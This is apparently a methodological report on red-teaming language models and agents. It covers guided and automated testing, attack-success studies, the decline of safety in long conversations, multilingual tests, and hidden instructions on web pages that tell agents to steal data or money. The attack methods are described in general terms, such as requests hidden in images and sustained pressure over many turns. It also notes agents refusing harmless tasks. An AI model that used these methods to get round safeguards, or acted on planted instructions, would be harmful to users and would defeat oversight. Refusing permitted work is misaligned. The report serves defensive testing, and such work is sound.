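In guided testing, a tester receives an entry from the list and tries to make the system produce the harmful output. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the possible damage and working back to how someone could cause it, rather than starting with a catalogue of attacks. Testers can narrow the search by considering what the system can do. A small model may not understand instructions in an unusual encoding, so testing it with encoded requests would probably waste time. The setting also matters, because the same model poses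 a much greater risk when summarising patient records than when helping with creative writing.

In guided testing, the red team found that simple, hand-written techniques often work as well as methods that compute an optimal input from the model's internals, and sometimes better. The latter need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide. In one operation, a model that reads both text and images usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when similar requests appeared inside an image.

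The design of a guided test depends on the harm, as Microsoft's test of an image generator for gender bias shows. The testers wrote prompts about people at work, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They sent each prompt to the generator 50 times and labelled the genders in the pictures by hand. Only the proportions across many outputs could verify this harm, because a single picture of a female secretary with a male boss is unobjectionable.

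In another case, testers examined how a chatbot replied to people in distress. They held conversations of several turns, posing as a user who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice, or expressed an intent to self-harm. The team had an entry for its list before it had a good harm criterion. It was still working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that would give testers the scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and the possible effects on users in order of severity.

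A benchmark sends the same fixed inputs to every model and compares the scores, so neither test could have come straight from one. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking because existing benchmarks measure notions of harm that people already have, and because no fixed set of inputs fits every product. When a new model seemed unusually persuasive, the red team asked whether a scammer could use it. They got it to accept a scammer's objective and connected it to speech software so that it could speak with a victim. This proof of concept didn't measure how many people would fall for the scam, but it let the team test for a harm that the benchmarks didn't cover.

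This flexibility makes red-team results hard to compare. Ofcom notes that the problem arises even within one organisation, because each exercise has its own inputs. The two methods can inform each other. For example, when a red team finds a weakness, someone can write a benchmark to track it. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that automated red teaming makes the two methods harder to tell apart, since a program that sends thousands of prompts and reports a success rate closely resembles a benchmark.

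Testers can't try to produce every listed harm. Under UK law it is a crime to make or possess child sexual abuse material, so a company that generated it would risk prosecution. The child-safety organisation Thorn suggests testing related abilities separately, such as whether a model can produce pornography and whether it can depict children. Ofcom reports that if a model can do both, this implies it could also produce the illegal material. This evidence is indirect, and a company that wants to rely on it needs legal advice.

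### Testing with and without mitigations

Microsoft advises testing successive versions of a product with its mitigations on and off. Suppose the kitchen team adds a filter that blocks recipes with short cooking times for poultry. If testers can't get a dangerous recipe from the new version, the filter may be responsible, or the testers may have chosen their inputs poorly. Sending the same inputs to the version without the filter helps show which explanation is right.

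Reusing old inputs isn't enough, because a filter can block the exact requests that led the team to write it and still let through reworded versions. Testers need time to adapt to the new defence, as a real attacker would. Microsoft's red team tested the Phi-3 models this way, with several rounds of attack and repair across many kinds of harm, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles. They warn that a repair may introduce new risks. For example, a kitchen assistant that has learned to avoid short cooking times might refuse to say how long to boil an egg, or recommend reheating rice for an hour.

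Experts told Ofcom that firms can find it hard to add safeguards after a red-teaming exercise, and that some skip this step because they are eager to launch. One expert said that firms are less likely to act on a weakness that appears only after a long exchange, such as 20 turns or more, because ordinary users rarely go on that long. That is reasonable for a recipe assistant, but much less so for a companion chatbot that people talk to for hours.

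### What to record

Microsoft suggests a shared spreadsheet with the date, the input, the output or a screenshot of it, and an identifier for finding the exchange again. Testers can read one another's rows to get ideas and avoid duplicating work.

A colleague can see from these fields what happened but often can't reproduce it, because replies vary from run to run and with the system prompt, the documents and the interface. A fuller record of one finding might look like this.

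| Field | Example for the kitchen assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Date and identifier | 14 May, conversation 0312 |
| Tester and instructions | Home cook; guided round on undercooked food, instruction sheet version 2 |
| System | Public app, with the versions of the model, system prompt and recipe collection |
| Mitigations | Cooking-time filter on |
| Input | The whole conversation, word for word, with any images or files |
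| Output | "Fry the chicken thighs for three minutes a side and serve" |
| Repeats | Unsafe cooking time in 3 of 20 runs |
| Judgement | Harmful under the criterion for undercooked food, according to a food-safety specialist |

The row on repeats is the easiest to neglect. A tester who gets a bad recipe on the twentieth try tends to save that reply and forget the other nineteen, but nobody can calculate an attack success rate without them. Microsoft warns against overwhelming testers with paperwork. Software can log the versions, settings and failed attempts, so testers need to write down only what they alone know, such as what they were trying to do and why the reply seemed wrong.

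### Automated red teaming

Anthropic once spent eight months collecting nearly 40,000 prompts from 324 crowdworkers, according to Ofcom. Automated red teaming can produce that many far more quickly. It commonly works as a loop between a generator, a target and a judge:

1. A generator, usually a language model, receives a goal such as "get the assistant to give an unsafe cooking time" and writes an input.
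2. The target, which is the system under test, replies.
3. A judge, usually another language model, scores the reply against a harm criterion.
4. The generator receives the reply and the score, revises its input and tries again, until the score passes a threshold or the budget runs out.

Some programs send a large batch of inputs without using feedback. Others train the generator to get better at attacking over time. Microsoft's red team built an open-source toolkit called PyRIT that supplies prompts, ways of rewriting them, ready-made attack strategies and scorers. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it moved their work from fully manual probing to manual work with automated support. The toolkit lets them cover more kinds of attack and repeat each one often enough to estimate how likely a failure is.

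Manual testing has weaknesses beyond its cost. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) notes that human testers can be inconsistent and can overlook routes of attack. Programs now outperform them on some tasks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to attack other models. The researchers took test environments containing hidden instructions that people had written to hijack an AI system, and had GPT-Red replace those instructions with its own. Its attacks had a substantially higher average success rate than those of the human red teamers or the other language models tested.

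However, people had designed the environments, and GPT-Red only had to supply the attack. The researchers caution that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not try. A program like this might find many ways to extract the poison recipe from the kitchen assistant, but someone would first have to identify poison recipes as a harm to test for.

The loop also depends on the judge's accuracy, because the generator keeps whatever the judge scores highly, including false alarms. It can therefore learn to exploit the judge's errors. A person reading the same replies would soon notice a false alarm, such as a "poison" that is only vinegar.

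A large number of attempts can also have very little variety. In a fictional example from Ofcom, a social media service tests a chatbot for content that promotes eating disorders. Staff write the first prompts by hand, and a language model turns them into 10,000 variations. If the handwritten prompts all use the persona of a teenager asking about diets, the variations will in effect use it too. Ofcom estimates that the exercise would take 143 person-days even with this automation. Running the test would take 55 of them, and the rest would be spent assembling the team, defining the harm, writing scenarios, analysing the results and reporting them.

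Testers can measure the variety of attacks separately from their volume. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts only unique, validated weaknesses. It checks whether each can be triggered again, has experts audit a sample for false alarms, and scores how far each attack is from known ones. It measures coverage by how many of six threat categories, which the researchers chose in advance, the program found weaknesses in. An attack with a high novelty score may therefore be a new way to cause a familiar harm.

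### How instructions change the result

Human and automated testers both need someone to write their instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, studied what difference the wording makes. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods (38 manual and 190 automated) and found thirteen ways in which the instructions or their setting differed. Instructions ranged from one sentence to more than five hundred words. Some asked testers to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single risk and its subcategories. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two teams testing the same system for the same harm might therefore have given their testers very different instructions and time limits.

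The researchers then ran an experiment with language models as the attackers. They took five sets of instructions written for human testers by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three domains of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy) at three levels of specificity, which gave 45 sets in total. For physical harm, the low level named only "physical harm", the medium level named loss of life, and the high level added instructions for making a particular poison.

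An attacking model, GLM-4.7-Flash, produced 100 attacks from each set and refined them with a standard automated loop. The researchers aimed the attacks at five models with openly available weights, for a total of 22,500 attempts. Of these, 20,812 were valid, because some targets failed to respond properly. A single judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

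| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate | Type of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specificity of the named harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% | Experimental |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% | Observational |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% | Observational |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% | Observational |

All four differences were statistically significant. The evidence for specificity and domain of harm is experimental because the researchers deliberately varied both within each template. They did not manipulate length, examples or definitions, but recorded these features in the finished instructions.

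This matters most for the largest gap in the table. The template alone determined whether instructions contained examples or definitions, and there were only five templates. The difference between 21.7 and 14.4 percent is therefore a difference between organisations' instructions, which also varied in tone, rules and suggested strategies. Feffer and colleagues tried to adjust for these other features statistically but acknowledge that they may still explain part of the effect. They suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a definition may provoke a refusal. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. The evidence doesn't justify deleting a team's definitions, especially since its judges need them.

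The average for specificity hides opposite patterns in different domains.

| Domain | Low specificity | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

The partial recovery in attack success at high specificity came entirely from psychological harm. In the other two domains, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions named the harm more precisely. One explanation from Feffer and colleagues is that naming a severe harm, such as making a poison, leads a well-guarded model to refuse, while a broad request gets through. On GLM-5.2, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9 percent at low specificity to 5.1 percent at medium, and was 5.3 percent at high. But the fall came before the instructions mentioned any poison, so changing "physical harm" to "loss of life" seems to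 have been enough to cause it. Each domain also had only one specific harm at the high level, so a different choice of psychological harm might have removed the recovery.

To compare the instructions with other influences, the researchers estimated how much success typically varied between domains and between target models. A typical shift in the domain of harm changed the odds of success about 1.24-fold, and a typical shift in the target about 1.31-fold. Shifts of these sizes would raise a 17 percent success rate to about 20 and 21 percent. The researchers conclude that the choice of harm to look for matters nearly as much as the choice of model to test. Both estimates are rough because the study covered only three domains and five targets, and a more varied group of targets could have widened the gap between them. Attacks on a proprietary frontier model succeeded less often overall, but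 the instructions had similar effects. These effects also held when the frontier model did the attacking.

These results come from programs, which may respond to wording differently from people, and one judge produced all the scores. The experiment still supports recommending that teams publish the instructions behind any success rate they report. Where the exact text would help attackers, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing its length, specificity, examples and other features instead.

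### Should testers have a list?

Friedler, Singh and colleagues conclude in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* that red teaming works better when the conditions for success are clear, so that everyone can agree that a tester has found a flaw. The researchers, from Data & Society, a US research institute, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, attended a public red-teaming event in August 2023 at DEFCON, a large security conference, where more than 2,200 people tested eight language models. The organisers had set 21 challenges in advance, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to claim that it was a licensed therapist. Testers can easily agree on whether a credit card number has leaked, but the researchers expect much less from a test for "fairness", because team members may disagree about whether an output is fair.

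Microsoft's guide starts from the opposite concern, that a team with a list will find only what is on it. A security practitioner interviewed by Singh and colleagues went further, saying that much of what people call red teaming of generative AI is ordinary checking that should happen before any release, and that red teams are for "the stuff you haven't considered".

The DEFCON event had the weakness that Microsoft's guide tries to avoid. As Friedler and colleagues themselves point out, fixing the challenges in advance ruled out finding "unknown unknowns", and some participants doubted that the exercise counted as red teaming at all. If the kitchen team had tested only for poison recipes and short cooking times, nobody would have had a reason to report the kidney beans. (Why lists have such gaps is the subject of a later section.)

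Open-ended testing has the reverse problem. Testers choose what interests them, so the absence of a finding may mean only that nobody looked. Even at DEFCON, where testers were given set challenges, the credit card challenge drew more than 2,000 submissions, while others drew little more than 1,000. Without set challenges, the imbalance could be much larger. Open-ended findings can also be hard to act on. If a tester reports that the assistant is "preachy about sugar", the team has to decide whether this is a harm before it can decide whether the tester has verified one.

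The experiment on instructions doesn't settle the matter, even though the broadest instructions appeared to work best. Even those named a domain of harm, so none was open-ended. The researchers also counted successful attacks, so a broad instruction that produced a hundred familiar successes would have scored higher than one that revealed a single new harm.

Part of the disagreement disappears if testers explore freely and the team judges each finding against a written criterion afterwards. A team does roughly this when it uses the approaches in sequence. Testers find the kidney beans in the open-ended round, the team writes a definition, and testers then use the guided round to look for a flaw that everyone can recognise. Microsoft expects new harms to turn up in the guided rounds too, and wants teams to add them to the list and reconsider their priorities.

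The sequence works less well if testers run the open-ended round only once. A list from the first round can't cover features that the developers add later, and testers who have read it will tend to look for similar harms. A team could reserve part of every round for free exploration, preferably by people who haven't seen the list. Friedler and colleagues similarly think red teaming is more likely to find unexpected failures when outsiders take part.

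People can also disagree about what counts as the harm, whatever sequence the testers follow. In the test for gender bias, two people could agree on how many of the 50 secretaries were women but disagree about whether the result was biased, because one might compare it with an equal split and the other with the actual share of women among secretaries. A written definition can tell testers which comparison to use, but people who reject that comparison will not accept the result as a verified harm.

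## How are the conditions under which a harm occurs established?

When a red teamer finds the kitchen assistant recommending three minutes a side for chicken thighs, most details in the log are probably unrelated to the fault. The tester identifies the relevant ones by changing details and counting how often the fault returns.

### Rerunning, varying and shortening the input

The tester first reruns the input unchanged, in a new conversation each time, to get a baseline rate of harmful outputs. The original output shouldn't count towards this rate. The tester is rerunning the input only because that output was harmful, so including it would make the rate too high.

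The tester then changes one factor at a time. Suppose the user wrote: "I have twenty minutes, my oven is broken and my daughter hates garlic. How do I cook chicken thighs?" The tester removes the time limit and keeps everything else. If the share of responses with unsafe cooking times falls from 12 percent to 1 percent over a few hundred runs, the time limit is probably one of the conditions under which the harm occurs. If the tester had also switched to a newer model, either change could explain the fall.

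When the input is a twenty-message conversation or a ten-page document, testing every detail separately takes too long. The tester can delete half of the input and test the rest. If the harmful output still occurs, the deleted half wasn't needed to produce it, and the tester halves what remains. If the harmful output disappears, the tester restores the deleted text and tries removing smaller pieces. Programmers shorten bug reports the same way, stopping when removing anything more makes the bug disappear.

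With a language model, the fault may also disappear by chance. If it occurs in 12 percent of runs, ten runs of a shortened input will miss it about 28 percent of the time, even when the deleted text was irrelevant. With thirty runs, the figure falls to about 2 percent. Deleting text can also hide a second trigger. If the user mentions a twenty-minute limit and guests at the door, either may be enough to make the model shorten the cooking time. The tester can delete one, see that the fault persists, and wrongly conclude that the deleted detail has no effect.

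### Crossing two factors

Some effects appear only when the tester changes factors together. In an invented example, a team asks the kitchen assistant for a chicken recipe 200 times in each of four settings. The user is either in a hurry or not, and the assistant either has a database of checked recipes or doesn't. This is a factorial design, in which the team tests every level of one factor with every level of the other.

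| Setting | Unsafe cooking times | Rate | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline: no hurry, no database | 2 of 200 | 1.0% | 2 / 198 |
| Hurry, no database | 24 of 200 | 12.0% | 24 / 176 |
| No hurry, database | 1 of 200 | 0.5% | 1 / 199 |
| Hurry and database | 5 of 200 | 2.5% | 5 / 195 |

The odds are the number of unsafe replies divided by the number of safe ones. Dividing the odds with hurry by the odds without it gives an odds ratio, which measures the effect of hurry:

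- Without the database: (24 / 176) / (2 / 198) = **13.5**
- With the database: (5 / 195) / (1 / 199) ≈ **5.1**

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Here the database seems to weaken the effect of hurry. With the database, failures fell from 2 to 1 for unhurried users and from 24 to 5 for hurried users. Chance alone would produce the second difference less than once in a thousand such experiments. A team that changed only one factor at a time from the baseline would not have tested hurry and the database together. It would have seen only the fall from 2 to 1 and might have dropped the database as useless.

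The comparison of 1 failure with 5 is much weaker. If hurry made no difference once the assistant had the database, the six failures would split by chance at least as unevenly as five to one about 22 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio of 5.1 runs from about 0.6 to 44, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a very large one. One more failure in the unhurried setting would have cut the ratio to 2.5. If the true rates are 0.5 and 2.5 percent, the team would need roughly 600 runs in each setting for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

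Whether the example shows an interaction also depends on the scale. In percentage points, hurry adds 11 without the database and 2 with it, and the difference of 9 points is too large to attribute to chance. The two odds ratios, 13.5 and 5.1, are too uncertain to tell apart. Both results can hold because the same odds ratio adds fewer points to a lower starting rate. If hurry multiplied the odds by 13.5 in both cases, it would add 11 points to a rate of 1 percent but only about 6 to a rate of 0.5 percent. Percentage points are more useful for estimating how many cooks get a dangerous recipe, and odds ratios for asking whether hurry has the same proportional effect everywhere. The team should say which scale it is using when it reports an interaction.

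### Wording

In the example, the team tests "hurry" with one sentence in a request for one dish. Even 200 runs show only how the assistant responds to that sentence. To make a claim about hurried users, the team would need to test several ways of expressing hurry and several recipes.

*AssurAI* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a Korean safety dataset of 11,480 examples across text, images, video and audio. Its eight types of prompt give testers a ready-made list of forms to try, including a plain question, a multiple-choice question, a role-play, a request that treats the model as an expert, and a dialogue that moves gradually towards a risky topic. A tester who wants to know whether role-play matters has to make the same request as a role-play and as a plain question. If the role-plays ask about weapons and the plain questions ask about insults, any difference in the results could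 come from the subject rather than the form.

### Length of conversation

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI suggested that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, but gave no failure rates.

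*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured how safety declined over long conversations in three open models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. Each conversation started with a harmful request, either for specialised medical advice or for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing for an answer, and a safety classifier labelled every reply.

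| Assistant's reply | Share of safe replies, lowest to highest |
| --- | --- |
| 1st | 85–100% |
| 6th | 38–61% |
| 51st | 15–44% |

The ranges cover the six combinations of model and request. For the first six replies, the researchers explored every branch of a conversation in which each side gave two responses at every step. Longer conversations have too many branches for this, so the researchers sampled 2,500 single paths per combination.

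These models gave way under sustained pressure, but the results don't isolate the effect of conversation length, because the content of the history and the latest user message also change as a conversation grows. Salmani and Lewis argue that increasingly harmful user messages can't explain the decline, because the classifier rated the simulated user's messages as safer over time while the assistant's replies got worse. They caution that a harmless-looking message, such as "and what comes next?", can still pursue the harmful goal. A tester could separate length from pressure by making the same request after fifty friendly messages about cooking and after fifty messages of pleading. The labels come from a single classifier, and the researchers left human checks to later work.

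*Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) varied the length of conversations and their scaffolding (the structure around the question) in a controlled experiment. Models answered factual questions with "true", "false" or "I don't know", so the experiment measured accuracy, not harm. The effects depended on both the length and the particular scaffolding, which is a reason to doubt that length has the same effect in all conversations.

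Real conversations can show that some faults arise only after the first reply. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply broke no requirement but a later one did. A test of first replies would have missed these faults. But because the researchers chose conversations that had gone wrong later, the set can't be used to estimate how often longer conversations go wrong.

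OpenAI later changed both its models and its tests. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes a new test set of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because they were likely to cause failures. The company estimated that its latest models remained over 95 percent reliable in longer conversations. It also reported that the October version of GPT-5 stayed safer as conversations about self-harm or suicide grew longer.

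OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further training to recognise warning signs that build up gradually. In the company's internal tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50 percent improvement could be a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent.

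### Language and culture

Government institutes have jointly tested how the language of a request affects a model's replies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the international network of AI safety institutes, includes institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK. In one of the network's joint tests, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) gave two open models requests in ten languages (*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The requests covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override the model's instructions. Native speakers helped validate the translations, and human annotators judged the replies.

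Overall, replies in English were slightly more acceptable than replies in other languages. For privacy requests, however, English scored about 8 percentage points below the best other language on one model and 14 points below on the other. Averaging over the harms would have hidden this reversal. The main results come from one run per language, so small differences may be due to chance.

Translation can also change whether a request tests for a harm. The institutes' annotators judged the Cantonese replies by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One request was meant to test for copyright violations involving T.S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but the poem's copyright in Canada had expired in 2016, so helping with the request would have been legal there.

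Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used a statistical model to separate the possible causes of an unsafe reply. They sent 315 harmful requests in ten languages to 61 configurations of models from five companies, and collected ten replies to each. (A configuration here is a model with particular sampling settings.) Their formula for the probability of a safe reply is:

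P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. In the first inner bracket, θ is the model's general tendency to reply safely, and δ adjusts this for the language. In the second, β is the request's difficulty in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is the extra difficulty of this request in this language. The factor α reflects how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. For English, δ, γ and τ are zero.

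The term τ is an interaction. If a model is slightly less safe in Swahili than in English, and equally so on every subject, δ or γ can account for the drop. If it handles insults equally well in both languages but complies more often with harmful requests about theft in Swahili, τ is needed to account for the difference. High values of τ clustered in requests about physical harms such as theft and weapons. Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ, although a few severe mistranslations produced extreme values.

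English had the highest rate of unsafe replies for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok. The Grok configurations gave unsafe replies to 22.0 percent of requests in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had failed to understand the other languages, but correcting for this changed the rates by less than one percentage point. With a second dataset, English had the highest rate for 22 of 53 configurations. These included eight Grok configurations, down from 16, and eight from OpenAI's GPT family, so the pattern depended on the requests as well as the model.

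Language effects are even harder to interpret in agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the network's agent test, gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks offered opportunities to commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Average pass rates across languages were about 46 percent for the first model and 23 percent for the second. Only the first model did better in English.

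A low pass rate didn't always mean the agent had done something dangerous, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't operate the tools. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks ended in such execution failures. The institutes had to translate parts of the tools as well as the tasks, and a name that no longer matched could break a tool. A lower score in Telugu might therefore reflect a broken tool rather than weaker safeguards. The results are older than the report's date suggests, since the network first published them in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

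### Instructions, documents and tools

Whether a harm occurs can depend on an application's instructions and documents as well as the user's words, as Indira Saravanan's test with different documents showed. A tester can easily introduce such a condition by accident, as the multilingual joint test shows. When the institutes tested attempts to override instructions, they put the system instructions and the user's text in a single message. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that this made it less clear which instructions the model should follow. The same attacks might have succeeded less often in a product with a separate system prompt.

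Whether a document triggers a harm also depends on its format. In the agent test, some web pages and social media profiles contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. Agents sometimes copied these instructions as ordinary text instead of acting on them. An agent that ignores a clumsy hidden instruction may still follow a realistic one, so the tester should vary how the instruction appears before concluding that the agent is resistant.

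In part of the same exercise, two agents attempted 119 hacking tasks ten times each. The institutes then varied the agents' tools and instructions, changing one setting at a time and holding the others constant. Neither adding instructions about reasoning nor removing a tool had a significant effect on whether the agents solved the tasks. This tested capability rather than harm, but the same design works for harmful outputs.

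Despite the result for tools, the tools may still have mattered. The agents could run commands through Bash, a standard command-line program, or write scripts in Python, and each can do much of the other's work. When the institutes removed one, the agent could use the other. Only a setting with neither tool would show how much the agents depended on having at least one, for the same reason that the kitchen team needed a setting with both hurry and the database.

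### Sampling settings

Temperature had different effects in different tests. In the hacking exercises, one model solved fewer tasks at higher temperatures and the other showed no clear change. The second model's software excluded the least probable tokens, which may have limited the effect of a higher temperature. South Korea's institute ran the fraud and leakage tasks five times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1 and found no significant difference.

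Zhang and colleagues found that, within a model family, configurations with higher temperatures gave more unsafe replies. But their four configurations also differed in top-p, a setting that restricts the model to the most probable tokens, so temperature may not account for the whole difference.

### Filters and model versions

When an application has an output filter, a harmful reply reaches the user only if the model produces it and the filter lets it through. In August 2025, OpenAI said that its systems sometimes failed to block content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated the content's severity, and that it was adjusting the thresholds.

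Suppose the kitchen model gives hurried users an unsafe cooking time in 12 percent of replies and a filter stops four out of five of these, so users see an unsafe time in 2.4 percent of replies. If testers record only what users see, they can't tell whether a new wording affected the model or the filter. The phrase "a quick sear", for example, might leave the model's behaviour unchanged but make the filter less likely to stop unsafe replies. Testers can distinguish these effects by logging each reply before and after filtering.

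Test results can change a lot between versions of a model with the same public name. On more than 1,000 conversations about mental health, OpenAI's automated tests rated 27 percent of replies from the August version of GPT-5 as meeting the company's standards, and 92 percent from the October version. OpenAI designed these conversations to be hard, so the figures aren't rates for ordinary use.

The model can even change during a conversation. In a September 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the product might switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, and that it made this choice separately for each message. A tester who adds a sentence about grief to a request might therefore be comparing two models without knowing it. The company can also update a product between test sessions. If the kitchen team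 runs all its unhurried requests on Monday and all its hurried ones on Tuesday, an update on Monday night could look like an effect of hurry. Running the two kinds of request in random order prevents this.

### The user's situation

Whether a reply is harmful can depend on the user's circumstances. A recipe with soft unpasteurised cheese is reasonable for most adults but dangerous for someone who has said she is pregnant. The tester has to vary the circumstances and the request separately, and the harm criterion has to specify how the circumstances affect whether a reply is judged harmful.

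According to OpenAI, a request that seems ordinary by itself may mean something different after signs of distress or an intention to hurt someone, even if those signs appeared in an earlier chat. In May 2026, the company therefore introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In tests across several conversations, OpenAI reported that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. Testers who open a new account for every run would miss both the original fault and the improvement.

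### Separating the outcome from its trigger in agents

For agents, testers need to record the harmful outcome separately from its trigger. Suppose a version of the kitchen assistant can order groceries and spends £400 on saffron. The outcome is a financial loss, and the trigger might have been a hidden instruction on a recipe website or a mistake between grams and kilograms. Blocking hidden instructions would not prevent the unit mistake. The same hidden instruction might also have led the assistant to send the user's address to a stranger, which is a different outcome.

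*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated test that uses one list of ten outcomes, such as data loss or unauthorised access, and a separate list of twelve triggers, such as hidden instructions or the misuse of a tool. Each scenario starts with a harmless user request, for instance to email a weekly report to a client named in a shared document. The agent may take five steps that each look acceptable and still end up sending an internal report outside the company.

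The researchers ran 250 scenarios on each of four recent models in a simulated environment with 914 tools. They counted harm only when two language-model judges agreed that it had occurred. They confirmed harm in 7.6 percent of scenarios for Claude Opus 4.8 and 31.6 percent for GLM-5.2, with the other two models in between. Also counting scenarios where only one judge found harm would have raised the rates by 15 to 30 percentage points. Each result comes from a single run of the whole procedure.

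When a scenario caused harm, the program replaced tools that seemed inessential and kept the trigger. Of these variants, 27.7 percent also caused harm, compared with 18.0 percent of scenarios built from random sequences of tools. This suggests that some weaknesses were not specific to one set of tools, but it doesn't prove that the named trigger caused the harm. The program chose a trigger when it wrote each scenario, and the judges assessed whether that trigger was plausible. A tester could get stronger evidence by rerunning the same scenario without the trigger to see whether the harm disappeared.

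### Too many combinations

The factors described so far, from wording to the user's situation, number at least nine. A full factorial design, which tests every combination, would have 2⁹ = 512 settings even with only two levels per factor. At 200 runs per setting, a judge would have to assess 102,400 replies. Agents add many more combinations, because 914 tools can form about 764 million sequences of three. Jung and colleagues reduce the search by linking two tools only if one can supply something the next one needs, which leaves 29,367 of about 835,000 possible pairs. Even so, their scenarios used fewer than half of the tools on any model.

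A team can test a carefully chosen fraction of the settings, perhaps 64 of the 512, and still estimate the effect of each factor. But it then cannot tell some of the interactions apart, so it has to decide beforehand which interactions are likely to matter, and it may be wrong.

Testing many factors also produces false findings. If none of nine factors has any effect and the team tests each at the usual 5 percent threshold, there is about a 37 percent chance that at least one will appear to matter. The team should confirm a promising condition with new runs before adding it to the risk list. It should also keep the confirmed comparison as a regression test and rerun it on each new version, because a condition found on one version may not hold on the next.

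### Conditions and mechanisms

A factor associated with failure may not cause it. In the hacking exercises, one model had used up its token allowance in about 81 percent of its failed attempts on the harder set, but its success rate hardly changed when the institutes doubled the allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens. Seah and colleagues concluded that the model was probably using its tokens on unproductive approaches.

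A factor that raises the rate in a controlled test may do so for several reasons. The kitchen assistant might shorten the cooking time to fit a hurried user's schedule. It might choose a correct time for thin strips of chicken and apply it to whole thighs. Or the word "quick" might cause the software to retrieve a bad recipe. To distinguish these explanations, the team could specify the cut of meat, inspect the retrieved documents, or supply the same documents with and without the word. If the retrieved recipe is the cause, correcting it would help, but telling the model to ignore requests for speed might not.

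## How often will the harm occur in use, and what does a test without failures show?

Suppose the kitchen team has confirmed that its assistant, without the recipe database, gives an unsafe cooking time in 12 percent of replies to hurried users and 1 percent of replies to everyone else. The team still can't say how many cooks will get an unsafe time, because that also depends on how many are in a hurry. If one chicken question in five comes from a hurried user, the overall rate is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 percent. If only one in twenty does, the rate is about 1.6 percent.

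Prevalence is the share of real conversations or replies that contain the harmful output. To estimate it, a team needs to know what users ask as well as how the system responds.

### Attack success rates and prevalence

A red team's success rate can differ greatly from the harm's prevalence in use. Suppose the assistant supplies a poison recipe in 30 percent of attempts to get one, but only one conversation in 100,000 includes such an attempt. The prevalence is then 3 in a million conversations. If 2 percent of conversations are about cooking chicken and 3.2 percent of those contain an unsafe cooking time, the prevalence of unsafe cooking times is 640 in a million. They are about 200 times as common as poison recipes, even though the assistant gives them in a much smaller share of the relevant conversations.

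OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how GPT-5.4 Thinking did on "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. It also reports how often the same kinds of output appeared in ChatGPT after the model's release.

| Kind of output | Unsafe replies to challenging prompts | Unsafe replies in use, per 100,000 |
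| --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 |

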